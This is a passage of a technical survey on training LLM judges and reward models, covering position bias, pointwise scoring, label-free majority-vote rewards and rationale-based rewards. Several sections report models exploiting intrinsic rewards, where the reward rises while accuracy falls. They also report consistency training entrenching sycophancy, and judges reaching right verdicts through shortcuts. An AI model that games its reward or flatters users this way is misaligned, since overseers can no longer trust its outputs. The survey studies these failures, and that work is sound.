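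Suppose every output is well formed, and the judge is right in 12 of 16 rollouts when the better answer comes first but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. Compared with rollouts in the same order, a correct rollout gets +0.58 when the better answer comes first and +1.73 when it comes second. Half of all 32 rollouts are correct, so the comparison across both orders adds +1 to each correct one. The totals are +1.58 and +2.73, so correct verdicts are reinforced more strongly in the order where they are rarer.

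The pooled comparison also gives a training signal to a judge that always answers "A". Its advantages are zero within each order, but across both orders its correct rollouts get +1 and its wrong ones get −1. Training therefore makes "A" less likely when the better answer is second, which neither of J1's rewards could do. This follows from the formula, but Xu and colleagues did not test such a judge separately.

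They started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and trained it on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and reading-comprehension problems. ReasoningJudgeBench is their own set of 1,483 difficult pairs. "Consistent" is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, whether or not that answer is correct.

| Training | JudgeBench: right in both | JudgeBench: consistent | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both | ReasoningJudgeBench: consistent |
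|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| GRPO, both orders, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| J4R | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

J4R leads on both benchmarks, but its margin depends on the number of rollouts. With 24 rollouts instead of 32, it was right in both orders on 40.7% of ReasoningJudgeBench, below both versions of ordinary GRPO with 32. With 64 it reached 44.7%, no better than with 32, so the four-point jump between 24 and 32 seems at least partly due to chance variation between runs. The specialised training also lowered accuracy on a test of helpfulness and safety judgments from 83.3% to 77.8%.

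Using the pooled advantage alone barely improved results. Xu and colleagues explain this with an example in which the best rollouts in the harder order earn 1.0 and get little credit because rollouts in the easier order earn 1.5. But their reward can only be 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5, so no rollout could earn 1.0 in their training. A likelier problem is that the pooled advantage reinforces every rollout in an easy order, even when all of them are correct and there is nothing to learn from comparing them.

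### Scoring each answer alone

A pointwise judge sees only one answer, so there is no order to swap. Labels are hard to find because a preference pair doesn't include the score each answer deserves. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair into two prompts, have J1 score each answer, and give a reward of 1 if the better answer receives the higher score, without setting a target for either score.

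The pointwise judge with 8 billion parameters reached 53.8% on PPE Correctness, about ten points above the position-consistent accuracy of the best pairwise version. The pointwise judge gave equal scores in 9.4% of the pairs, and these ties count as failures.

That comparison overstates the pointwise judge's advantage. A pairwise judge that guesses is right in both orders only 25% of the time, whereas a pointwise judge that assigns random scores ranks nearly half the pairs correctly. If each tie counts as half a success, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, while the pairwise judge with the consistency reward averages 58.3% over the two orders. The two are about equally good at picking the better answer, but the pointwise judge's verdict cannot change with the order of the answers.

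Averaging several scores for each answer makes ties less common, because two answers that both get a 7 on one attempt rarely have the same average over many. With 32 samples per answer, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.7% for the smaller judge and from 65.0% to 74.8% for the larger one. Breaking the smaller judge's ties at random would have added only 4.7 points, so averaging must also have corrected some wrong orderings. But each score takes 300 to 400 tokens, so comparing two answers this way takes more than 20,000.

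Pointwise judges can also have position effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that their scores can depend on the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores or the criteria.

A pointwise judge that makes up its criteria while reading each answer may hold different answers to different standards. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) has the judge write the criteria from the question alone and then apply the same list to every answer. With Qwen3-Max as an untrained judge, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 79.8% to 83.0%.

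They then trained a judge with 4 billion parameters to do the same. For each question, it writes four lists of criteria, and under each list it scores the better and the worse answer twice. Suppose that under one list the better answer scores 8 and 6 and the worse one scores 7 and 5. The better answer wins three of the four comparisons, so the list gets a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave the 8 gets 1 because it beats both scores of the worse answer, and the one that gave the 6 gets 0.5. Ties don't count as wins, so they lower the reward.

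This judge, CE-RM-4B, scored 69.7% on PPE Correctness and 73.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 53.8% and 57.7% for the pointwise J1 with 8 billion parameters. The two started from different models, and CE-RM-4B first imitated about 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max, so the gap is weak evidence about the reward. Better evidence comes from a comparison within the paper, where accuracy averaged over three benchmarks rose from 76.5% after imitation to 81.1% after reinforcement learning. When the imitation-only judge wrote the criteria and the fully trained one applied them, accuracy was 80.0%, which suggests that most of the gain came from better scoring and about one point from better criteria.

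Hu and colleagues also used their judge to train a chatbot, Qwen3-8B. The chatbot's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests for which strong models grade the answers, rose from 66.5 to 75.7. It rose to 71.0 with a judge trained without shared criteria.

### Agreement between pairwise and pointwise verdicts

A judge can also contradict itself by scoring one answer higher and then preferring the other in a direct comparison. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, train against both kinds of inconsistency in three stages. The judge first imitates written judgments. It then learns through DPO to prefer judgments unaffected by changes in answer order, length and formatting. Finally, it trains with GRPO and what they call a consistency reward.

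That reward works differently from J1's. A pairwise judgment receives 2 if its verdict agrees with a pair of reference scores and 0 otherwise. A pointwise score receives 2 minus its distance from the reference, with a minimum of 0. The program never compares the two kinds of output with each other. They come to agree only insofar as both approach the same reference, so the rule is closer to a verdict reward combined with a score reward.

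The trained judge's pairwise and pointwise verdicts agreed on 65.5% of a test set, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from. Yang and colleagues don't report this figure with individual training stages removed, so it is unclear which stages raised it. Removing the GRPO stage lowered agreement with human labels on PandaLM from 76.8% to 74.5%, and removing DPO lowered it to 75.7%. Their results tables don't include flip rates, so they don't show the effect on position bias.

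### Length, authority and majority opinion

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured 12 biases by planting misleading cues. To test for length and authority bias, they had a model lengthen the worse answer or add citations to it, and shorten the better answer or remove its citations. To test for majority-opinion bias, they stated in the prompt that most people prefer the worse answer. The length cue turned 41% of Qwen3-8B's originally correct verdicts wrong, the authority cue 13% and the majority-opinion cue 22%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the shares were 11%, 3% and 20%.

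Some of these changes are noise. Over all 12 biases, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right, which a cue favouring the worse answer should not cause. Qwen3-8B showed a much clearer sign of bias, with 766 verdicts going from right to wrong and 303 from wrong to right.

Zhou and colleagues then train judges with GRPO on pairs in which the worse answer contains the misleading cue, and report that this reduces bias while largely preserving general accuracy. The verdict reward can stay the same because a judge that follows the cue gets these pairs wrong. But if the worse answer always contains the cue, a judge can earn the full reward by learning the opposite bias, such as always choosing the shorter answer.

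Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, using multiple-choice questions with a made-up majority, such as a statement that 90% of people choose a certain option. When the majority was wrong in every training example, the model, Qwen3-4B, learned to resist wrong majorities. But the share of its answers that stayed the same after they added a correct majority fell from 90% to 71%.

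Their solution is to make the majority right in half the examples, so that following it is no better than guessing. They also add bonuses and penalties to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. When the majority is wrong, the model gets a bonus for being right and a penalty for following the majority. When the majority is right, the model gets no bonus for agreeing but is still penalized for a wrong answer. Training with the accuracy reward alone barely changed the results, even with balanced examples.

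With the full method, accuracy under a wrong majority rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. Accuracy without any cue also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%, so roughly half of the first increase reflects better answers in general. The gap between the two conditions, which is a better measure of the bias, shrank from 6.9 points to 1.1.

The training carried over to some other cues. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0% when the prompt contained a distracting remark, but only from 73.1% to 75.6% when it cited a false authority. Position bias did not improve. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the correct option came second and stayed above 90% when it came first. Training a model to resist misleading statements evidently doesn't make it ignore order, which needs its own training data or reward. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on open-ended judging.

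### Consistent but wrong

A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in either order, but it is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. J1's consistency reward gives no credit for those pairs because it also requires the verdict to match the label. Even so, much of the consistency that these methods add comes from judges giving the same wrong verdict in both orders.

J1's accuracy figures imply that the judge failed in both orders on about 22% of PPE Correctness pairs with the verdict reward and 27% with the consistency reward. Subtracting the reported flips instead gives 24% for the verdict reward, probably because some outputs had no readable verdict. The judge became right in both orders on only about half of the pairs where it stopped contradicting itself. Its average accuracy over the two orders fell by half a point.

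By the same calculation, the share of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose from 31% for the starting judge to 35% for J4R. Position-consistent accuracy improved by 7.4 points, but average accuracy over the two orders improved by only 1.4. EvalPlanner's 8-billion-parameter judge is a more extreme case. On PPE Correctness, it flipped its verdict on 25.7% of pairs, less often than any J1 pairwise judge of that size, but it was right in both orders on only 37.3%, also less often than any of them.

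## Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

J1's consistency reward still compares each verdict with a label. A label-free reward depends only on agreement, either among the judge's own rollouts or with other models. If this worked, a developer could train on any question with two answers, without collecting preferences or building synthetic pairs.

### The majority verdict as a label

The simplest label-free method comes from mathematics, where researchers call it test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). A model solves a problem several times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. In the formula from *JURY-RL* (2026), an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise. For a judge, the answer is its verdict, A or B.

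Suppose a judge compares two explanations of why the sky is blue, A and B, and A is better. Six of eight rollouts choose A and two choose B. The majority verdict is A, so the rewards and the update are the same as they would be with a true label.

On a second pair, the rollouts again split six to two for A, but this time B is better. The update is the same as before because the votes are the same. As with any wrong label, this update is the exact reverse of the one the correct label would produce.

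A becomes more likely in both cases. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how strong this pull is. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and β the price of drifting from the current model. If training continued on one round of majority rewards until it could gain no more, the new probability would be

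p* = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, odds of 3 to 1 become about 8 to 1 after one round and about 22 to 1 after two.

A single real update moves only part of this distance, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update makes some progress. They checked this by training on four mathematics problems separately. On one problem, the model gave the majority answer in 12.7% of 1,024 attempts at the start and 99.8% after 50 steps.

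When all the rollouts in a group agree, neither majority labels nor true labels produce an update, so the two lead to different training only when the rollouts disagree and the majority is wrong.

### ConsistRM

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, apply this idea to judges. They were concerned that votes early in training would be unreliable, so their labels also depend on earlier votes. For each pair:

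1. The judge writes eight rollouts. Each contains two to four criteria, a critique of both answers and a verdict, which counts as −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second.
2. A program averages the eight verdicts to get a current score.
3. It averages the provisional labels that the pair received earlier in training to get a memory score.
4. It adds the two scores, and the sign of the sum becomes the new provisional label. If the sum is zero, no readable rollout earns anything.
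5. A verdict that matches the label earns 1, and one that doesn't earns −1. An output in the wrong format gets −5.
6. Another model turns each critique into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program ranks the critiques by how similar they are to the others, and the highest-ranked ones earn an extra 0.1 if their verdict matches the label.

Suppose five rollouts choose the first answer and three choose the second. The current score is −0.25. If both earlier labels favoured the second answer, the memory score is +1 and the sum is +0.75. The label stays with the second answer, and the three minority rollouts earn the reward.

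The printed formula makes it very hard for new votes to outweigh the memory. The current score stays between −1 and +1, so even a unanimous vote against a consistent memory only brings the sum to zero. The label can reverse only on a later pass, and the judge makes just four passes through the data. Liang and colleagues report that label accuracy rose from 80% to 92% over 320 steps. Since the formula leaves little room for correcting old labels, the rise may come from doubtful pairs dropping out, or from the judge labelling some pairs for the first time after it had improved.

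Like JudgeLRM's confidence bonus, the critique bonus can have an effect out of proportion to its size. When all eight verdicts match the label, the bonus alone determines the update, and the judge learns to write typical critiques, whether or not they are good.

Liang and colleagues trained judges on pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, without using the human labels in the reward. The table shows average accuracy over RewardBench, PPE Preference, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RMB, which covers 49 kinds of real-world task.

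| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human-labelled data | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| GRPO with human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| GRPO with plain majority labels | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 73.5% |

ConsistRM beat GRPO with human labels by 1.2 and 1.0 points on these models, by 1.3 on Qwen3-14B and by 1.6 on Llama-3.1-8B. The average gain is about 1.3 points, though the abstract gives 1.5%. For Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the gain came from JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 51.1% to 56.1%, a difference of about 18 of 350 pairs. The other four scores changed by less than half a point each.

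Tests that removed parts of the method suggest that gaps of this size could be chance. Without the memory, ConsistRM is plain majority voting plus the critique bonus. That version of the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 70.4%, lower than both plain majority voting (71.7%) and the untrained model (70.9%). Either the bonus lowers the score when the labels are less reliable, or separate training runs can easily differ by a point.

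When its labels came from the memory alone, without current votes, the judge scored 72.3%, almost the same as with human labels. Under the formula, such labels never change. If the code follows the formula, this judge learned about as much from its own first guesses as from human preferences.

ConsistRM isn't completely free of human labels. Liang and colleagues used them to filter the training pairs, removing every pair on which the untrained judge agreed with the label in all eight attempts. The filter probably gave the judge little information about which answers were better, since unanimous verdicts produce no verdict update. But a developer without labels couldn't apply this filter, because they couldn't distinguish the pairs the judge always gets right from those it always gets wrong.

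### When self-agreement helps and when it collapses

He and colleagues sort label-free rewards by source. Intrinsic rewards come from the model itself, and measure either how certain it is about the words it writes or how much its attempts agree with each other. External rewards come from outside the model, for example from the next passage of an existing text or from a check that is much easier than the task, such as running a program. ConsistRM's rewards are intrinsic. He and colleagues argue that all intrinsic rewards work by strengthening preferences the model already has.

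They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority labels worked as well as training on true answers, and sometimes better, on three sets of competition problems. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the settings delayed this collapse but almost never prevented it. In the most stable run, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. ConsistRM also trains for four passes, and Liang and colleagues don't report any longer runs, so it is unclear whether their judges would also have collapsed with longer training.

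Other intrinsic rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led the model to write very short solutions, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led it to repeat itself. Majority voting was among the slowest to deteriorate.

Stability also depended on the amount of training data. With 32 or 128 problems, training stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. They therefore recommend intrinsic rewards for adapting a model to a small, specific set of problems.

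In their account, the best predictor of success is whether the answers a model favours at the start tend to be right. In a test on 25 separate problems, there were only three where training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct. In the other 22, it just made the model more certain.

To compare models, He and colleagues train each one on majority labels and record when fewer than 1% of its rewards match the true ones. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, and the test used less than a fifth of the computation that ordinary training did. The test needs true answers to check the rewards, although they describe it as needing none. The 1% threshold also wouldn't suit judges, because a judge that always chose A would still receive the correct reward on about half the pairs, so its collapse would show up as accuracy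 near 50%.

### Whether wrong majorities cancel out

One of these results is hard to explain if training only strengthens existing answers. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained it on those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other problems improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step combines the updates from many problems, and they found that a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push in the same direction. On five models, the expected update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers, within measurement error.

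They then reversed some of the true labels and measured how far the update's direction changed, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct solutions counted as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct, reduced it to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of the labels, the cosine was below zero, which means the update pointed partly away from the direction given by the true labels.

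All of this concerns models that solve problems. With a binary verdict, a wrong majority reverses the whole update for that pair, as in the second example above. Let G₁ be the sum of the correct updates for pairs where the majority is right, and G₂ the sum for pairs where it is wrong. Then

- true labels produce G₁ + G₂
- majority labels produce G₁ − G₂

If the judge's mistakes are a random mix, G₂ points in roughly the same direction as G₁ but is smaller, and majority labels only slow training. But if the judge favours long answers, the pairs its majority vote gets wrong will mostly be ones where the shorter answer is better. G₂ then consists largely of the updates that would correct the bias, and training applies them in reverse. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody has measured the size of the effect in judges.

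Even for solvers, similar updates did not produce equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of label, then took a majority vote over 64 attempts at each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. The vote's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true ones. They also found that labels from the frozen starting model gave much weaker updates than fresh labels, whereas ConsistRM seemed to benefit most from its old labels. Neither paper explains this difference.

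### Agreement among different models

If a model's mistakes are systematic, it will mostly repeat them when asked again. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) therefore compares a model's own majority answer with the majority answer of three other models.

The training method was simpler than reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem, a program kept up to two solutions whose final answer matched the target answer, and the model learned to imitate them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

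| Target answer | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Majority of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, the smaller model gained three times as much from the other models' answers as from its own. Liu attributes this to the models making different mistakes. But at least two of the three other models had 7 billion parameters, so they may just have been better at mathematics. That would also explain why the advantage disappeared for the larger model. Each result comes from a single training run, and on GSM8K the 7-billion-parameter model improved least when it learned from true answers, which suggests the results are quite noisy.

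Different models make somewhat different mistakes. Liu found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 across repeated samples from one model and 0.47 across models from different families. All the models made some of the same errors. On one chemistry question, for example, four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

Shared errors should be a bigger problem for judges, because a mathematics problem has many wrong answers, while a pair has only one wrong verdict. Liu's formula for the chance that all *M* models give the same wrong answer is

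s^M × (chance that all *M* are wrong)

where *s* is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most common wrong answer. For a verdict without ties, *s* is 1. Suppose that four judges are each right on 70% of pairs and that their errors correlate at 0.47, as the solvers' did. By Liu's formula, all four would then choose the wrong answer on about 11% of pairs, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent. With four samples from a single judge and a correlation of 0.68, the figure would be about 18%. Using different models would help, but it would still leave many mistakes that look like certainty.

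A second model can also supply a reward when there are no matching answers to count. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards a response according to how probable its wording is under another model. On open-ended instructions, the trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons with their untrained versions. A language model judged those comparisons, so part of the gain could come from a preference for familiar wording in both the reward and the judge.

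### Biases that agreement cannot reveal

A label-free reward depends only on the models' outputs, so reversing every true label in the training data would not change it. The reward therefore can't distinguish a judge that is consistently right from one that is consistently wrong, however much data it uses.

Suppose a judge chooses the first answer in 60% of its rollouts, whichever answer is better. The majority verdict will usually be the first answer, so training pushes the judge toward always choosing it. Every rollout then earns the full reward, yet the judge is right only half the time. Swapping the answers exposes this bias without any labels, but not a preference for long answers, a confident tone or a common misconception, since none of these depends on the order. Comparing different models exposes such a bias only if some of the models don't share it.

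Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, show that training for consistency can strengthen a fault that a model already shows consistently. They trained faults into open models and then applied seven label-free methods, most of which fine-tune a model on its own selected or revised outputs. Reward hacking became less common in 63% of runs, but sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, did so in only 25%. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training more often reduces reward hacking because it takes many forms, while sycophantic answers follow much the same template each time.

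The effect depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the models most judges start from. The experiments included no judge models and no reinforcement learning on majority verdicts.

A small set of labelled pairs, kept out of training, would reveal many of these faults. To test for a length bias, a developer could use 100 pairs in which the longer answer is better and 100 in which the shorter one is. If the judge is right on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, the gap is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A gap between 85% and 75% would be less than twice its standard error, and detecting it reliably would take around 400 pairs in each group.

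Such a test finds only biases that someone thought to look for. A random sample of labelled pairs measures overall accuracy, whatever causes the mistakes. The developer would need to repeat this check during training, because in He and colleagues' experiments the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. With 400 random pairs, a drop from 75% to 65% would be about three times its standard error.

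## Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Labelled pairs show how often a judge picks the better answer, but not whether it had a good reason. GPT-4 would have received the full verdict reward for its judgment on the bond purchases, despite the false claim it accepted. In 2026, several research groups measured how often judges reach the right verdict for bad reasons, and tried rewards that also depend on the rationale.

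### Lucky guesses

Suppose a judge reasons soundly in 40% of its rollouts and always reaches the right verdict when it does. In the other 60% it guesses, and half of the guesses are right. It is then correct in 40% + 30% = 70% of rollouts, and 30/70, or about 43%, of the correct ones are lucky guesses. The verdict reward is the same for these guesses as for correct verdicts reached by sound reasoning.

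In general, if a share *s* of rollouts is sound and the rest guess among *k* equally likely answers, the unsound share of correct rollouts is

((1 − *s*)/*k*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

With 100 possible answers instead of two, as in many mathematics problems, the unsound share falls from 43% to about 1.5%.

The reward still contains some information about the reasoning. A sound rollout receives 1, and a guess receives 0.5 on average. After GRPO standardises these rewards, a sound rollout has an advantage of about +0.65. A guess has an advantage of +0.65 when it is right and −1.53 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.44. Guessing therefore becomes less likely over many pairs. Lucky guesses add noise and slow this trend, but they don't reverse it.

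Shortcuts that are more accurate than chance are harder to train away. Suppose the longer answer is labeled better in 70% of the training pairs, while careful reasoning matches the label in 75%, because the judge makes some mistakes and some labels are wrong. Careful reasoning then earns only 0.05 more reward per rollout, on average, than picking the longer answer. If the two matched the label equally often, they would earn the same average verdict reward.

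### Checking rationales against human ones

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the rationales of several judges with human explanations from HelpSteer3, whose annotators wrote down why they preferred one answer. In one illustration, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution, and one answer mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. The human prefers the other answer because the first is historically inaccurate. The judge reaches the same, correct verdict but misses the inaccuracy. It calls both answers factually correct and chooses the second for its structure.

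To measure this at scale, they have a language model extract the main arguments from both explanations, leaving out minor quibbles, and compare them. Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that the human also made, and recall is the share of the human's arguments that the judge made. The similarity score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

By this measure, 44.24% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge came with a flawed rationale. The figure was 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On mathematics problems, the same models very rarely reached a correct answer through an invalid solution.

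The evidence that the measure itself works is thin. Zongqi Wang and colleagues labelled 49 rationales by hand as correct or not. Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing each rationale's main arguments with those in a human explanation, matched 45 of these labels, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini matched 42. With so few examples, GPT-5 mini's rate of 86% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Still, the human explanations clearly helped, because without them Gemini matched 36 of the labels and GPT-5 mini matched 24, about as many as random guessing would.

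In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured a much lower rate for the same model and dataset. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge the annotators' comments on each HelpSteer3 pair into one reference explanation, then check whether a judge's rationale named the deciding factors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts failed this check 12.4% of the time, compared with the 26.10% above. Gemini 3 Pro itself failed least often, at 5.6%, but it had written the references and done the grading. The flawed share therefore depends heavily on who writes the reference and how strictly a model compares rationales with it, so these figures are more useful for comparing judges than as absolute rates.

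### How outcome-only training changes the rationale

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how a judge's reasons change during training. They had GPT-5 break human annotators' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into short, specific points, an average of 4.37 per pair. The judge lists its five most important reasons, and another model matches them with the human points. Each reason can match only one point, so a broad remark cannot count several times. The score is the share of human points matched by the judge's reasons, with partial credit for partial matches.

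In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, each within 100 characters. Human annotators criticized the first answer for never naming the product, using hashtags and exceeding the limit. Like the annotators, OpenAI's o3-mini chose the second answer, but partly because that answer's heading read "Under 100 Characters". It never checked the length, and its reasons matched none of the four human points. The larger o3 counted the characters, noticed the missing name and matched three of the points.

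Outcome-only training lowered this score modestly, from 0.251 to 0.211, or from roughly 1.1 human points per pair to 0.9. On creative writing, where a different group of annotators wrote the reference points, the score fell further, from 0.239 to 0.168.

The kind of reasons the judge gave changed more. Before training, 17.76% of its reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. After outcome-only training, 61.97% did. Binghai Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often decides on a winner first and then praises it. They also found more reasons that concerned only style or that nobody could check against the answers. They think careful checking takes effort but hardly affects the reward, so the judge gradually stops doing it.

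Part of the fall in agreement may come from how the human lists were built. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only "problem/error-type points" and ignore neutral statements. A reason such as "B gives a correct proof" can hardly match a list of faults, even if it is true and decisive. A judge that moves from criticising the worse answer to praising the better one would therefore agree less with the lists, even if its reasoning got no worse. The rise in style-only and uncheckable reasons is harder to explain this way.

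Lai and colleagues tested outcome-only training independently, with PPO instead of GRPO. Their results show the share of correct verdicts with a flawed rationale before and after training:

| Benchmark | 8B, before | 8B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 40.0% | 46.9% |
| RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 20.1% | 29.0% |
| PPE Preference | 45.2% | 47.4% | 36.9% | 45.7% |

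The larger judge's rationales became clearly worse on all three benchmarks, while the smaller judge's barely changed. Outcome-only training evidently doesn't always make rationales worse, but neither study found that it reliably improves them.

Binghai Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can keep hidden goals and pursue them later. The judges in their experiments had learned shortcuts that happened to earn the reward, and nothing in the results suggests that they had hidden goals or were trying to mislead anyone.

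### Paying for the rationale as well

Both Wang teams then trained judges with GRPO on a reward that includes agreement with human reasons. Zongqi Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the verdict reward:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the rationale's F1 score exceeds 0.5

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. A good rationale adds no reward if the verdict is wrong, because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed rationales.

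Only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs had human explanations. For the rest, they trained a second model, called MetaRM, to predict the reward from the judge's rationale, and kept updating it as the judge changed. In a smaller experiment with human explanations for half the data, they gave the bonus on that half and the plain verdict reward on the other. This worked worse than using the verdict reward throughout. They attribute this to conflicting signals.

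The rationale bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an increase in average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply instead of adding:

reward = verdict reward × AP

Average precision (AP) rewards a judge for recovering the human points and for listing them early. For each reason that matches a human point, a program calculates the share of reasons that match, from the top of the list through that one. It adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points, and the judge's first and third reasons match. AP is then (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, AP would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

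The multiplicative reward is much stricter. It gives 0 to a right verdict whose reasons match no human point, the same as a wrong verdict, whereas the additive reward gives every right verdict at least 1.

The table compares the resulting judges with outcome-only ones trained on the same data:

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% | 76.8% |
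| 14B, verdict × AP | 86.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| 30B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| 30B, verdict × AP | 87.1% | 82.0% | 84.6% |

Agreement with human reasons on HelpSteer3 rose to 0.372, about 1.6 points per pair, and one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons. The fall in praise is unsurprising because the human lists contained only faults, so praise could earn almost no reward.

The gain in verdict accuracy appeared at both model sizes and is larger than the two or three points that separate many judges in this field. But human reasons may not be its only cause. Both rationale rewards, like the extra terms for format and scores, let the judge keep learning from pairs on which all its verdicts are right. Neither team ran a control to separate this effect from the content of the human reasons, such as rewarding matches with reasons written for a different pair.

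The rise in agreement may also come partly from memorization. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that HelpSteer3's training and validation sets overlap. After they removed ties, multilingual items and duplicates within each set, about 918 of the 1,553 remaining validation items were exact copies of training items. Binghai Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3's explanations and drew their 1,000 test pairs from the same dataset, so the judge's training data may have included some of the human points used in the test. On creative writing, where this could not happen, agreement rose only from 0.239 to 0.253. It fell to 0.168 after outcome-only training, so the rationale reward at least prevented a decline there.

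### Judges as rewards for other models

Unsound reasons matter most when a judge trains another model, since a judge that likes bullet points will get bullet points.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained two copies of the same chatbot for 100 steps each, one with a 7-billion-parameter judge that had been trained with the rationale bonus and the other with a judge of the same size trained without it. On Arena-Hard v2, averaged over four grading models, the chatbot trained by the judge with the bonus won 52.33% of comparisons and the other won 39.41%, with the rest tied. The winner's answers were also shorter, so length doesn't explain its win. The margin ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader to less than 6 with Kimi K2.5.

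The judges also picked from eight programs for each problem in HumanEval+, a programming test that checks code by running it, whereas Arena-Hard uses a model as the grader. Without selection, the chatbot's programs were right 77.13% of the time. The judge with the bonus raised this to 85.98%, while the outcome-only judge lowered it to 75.00%.

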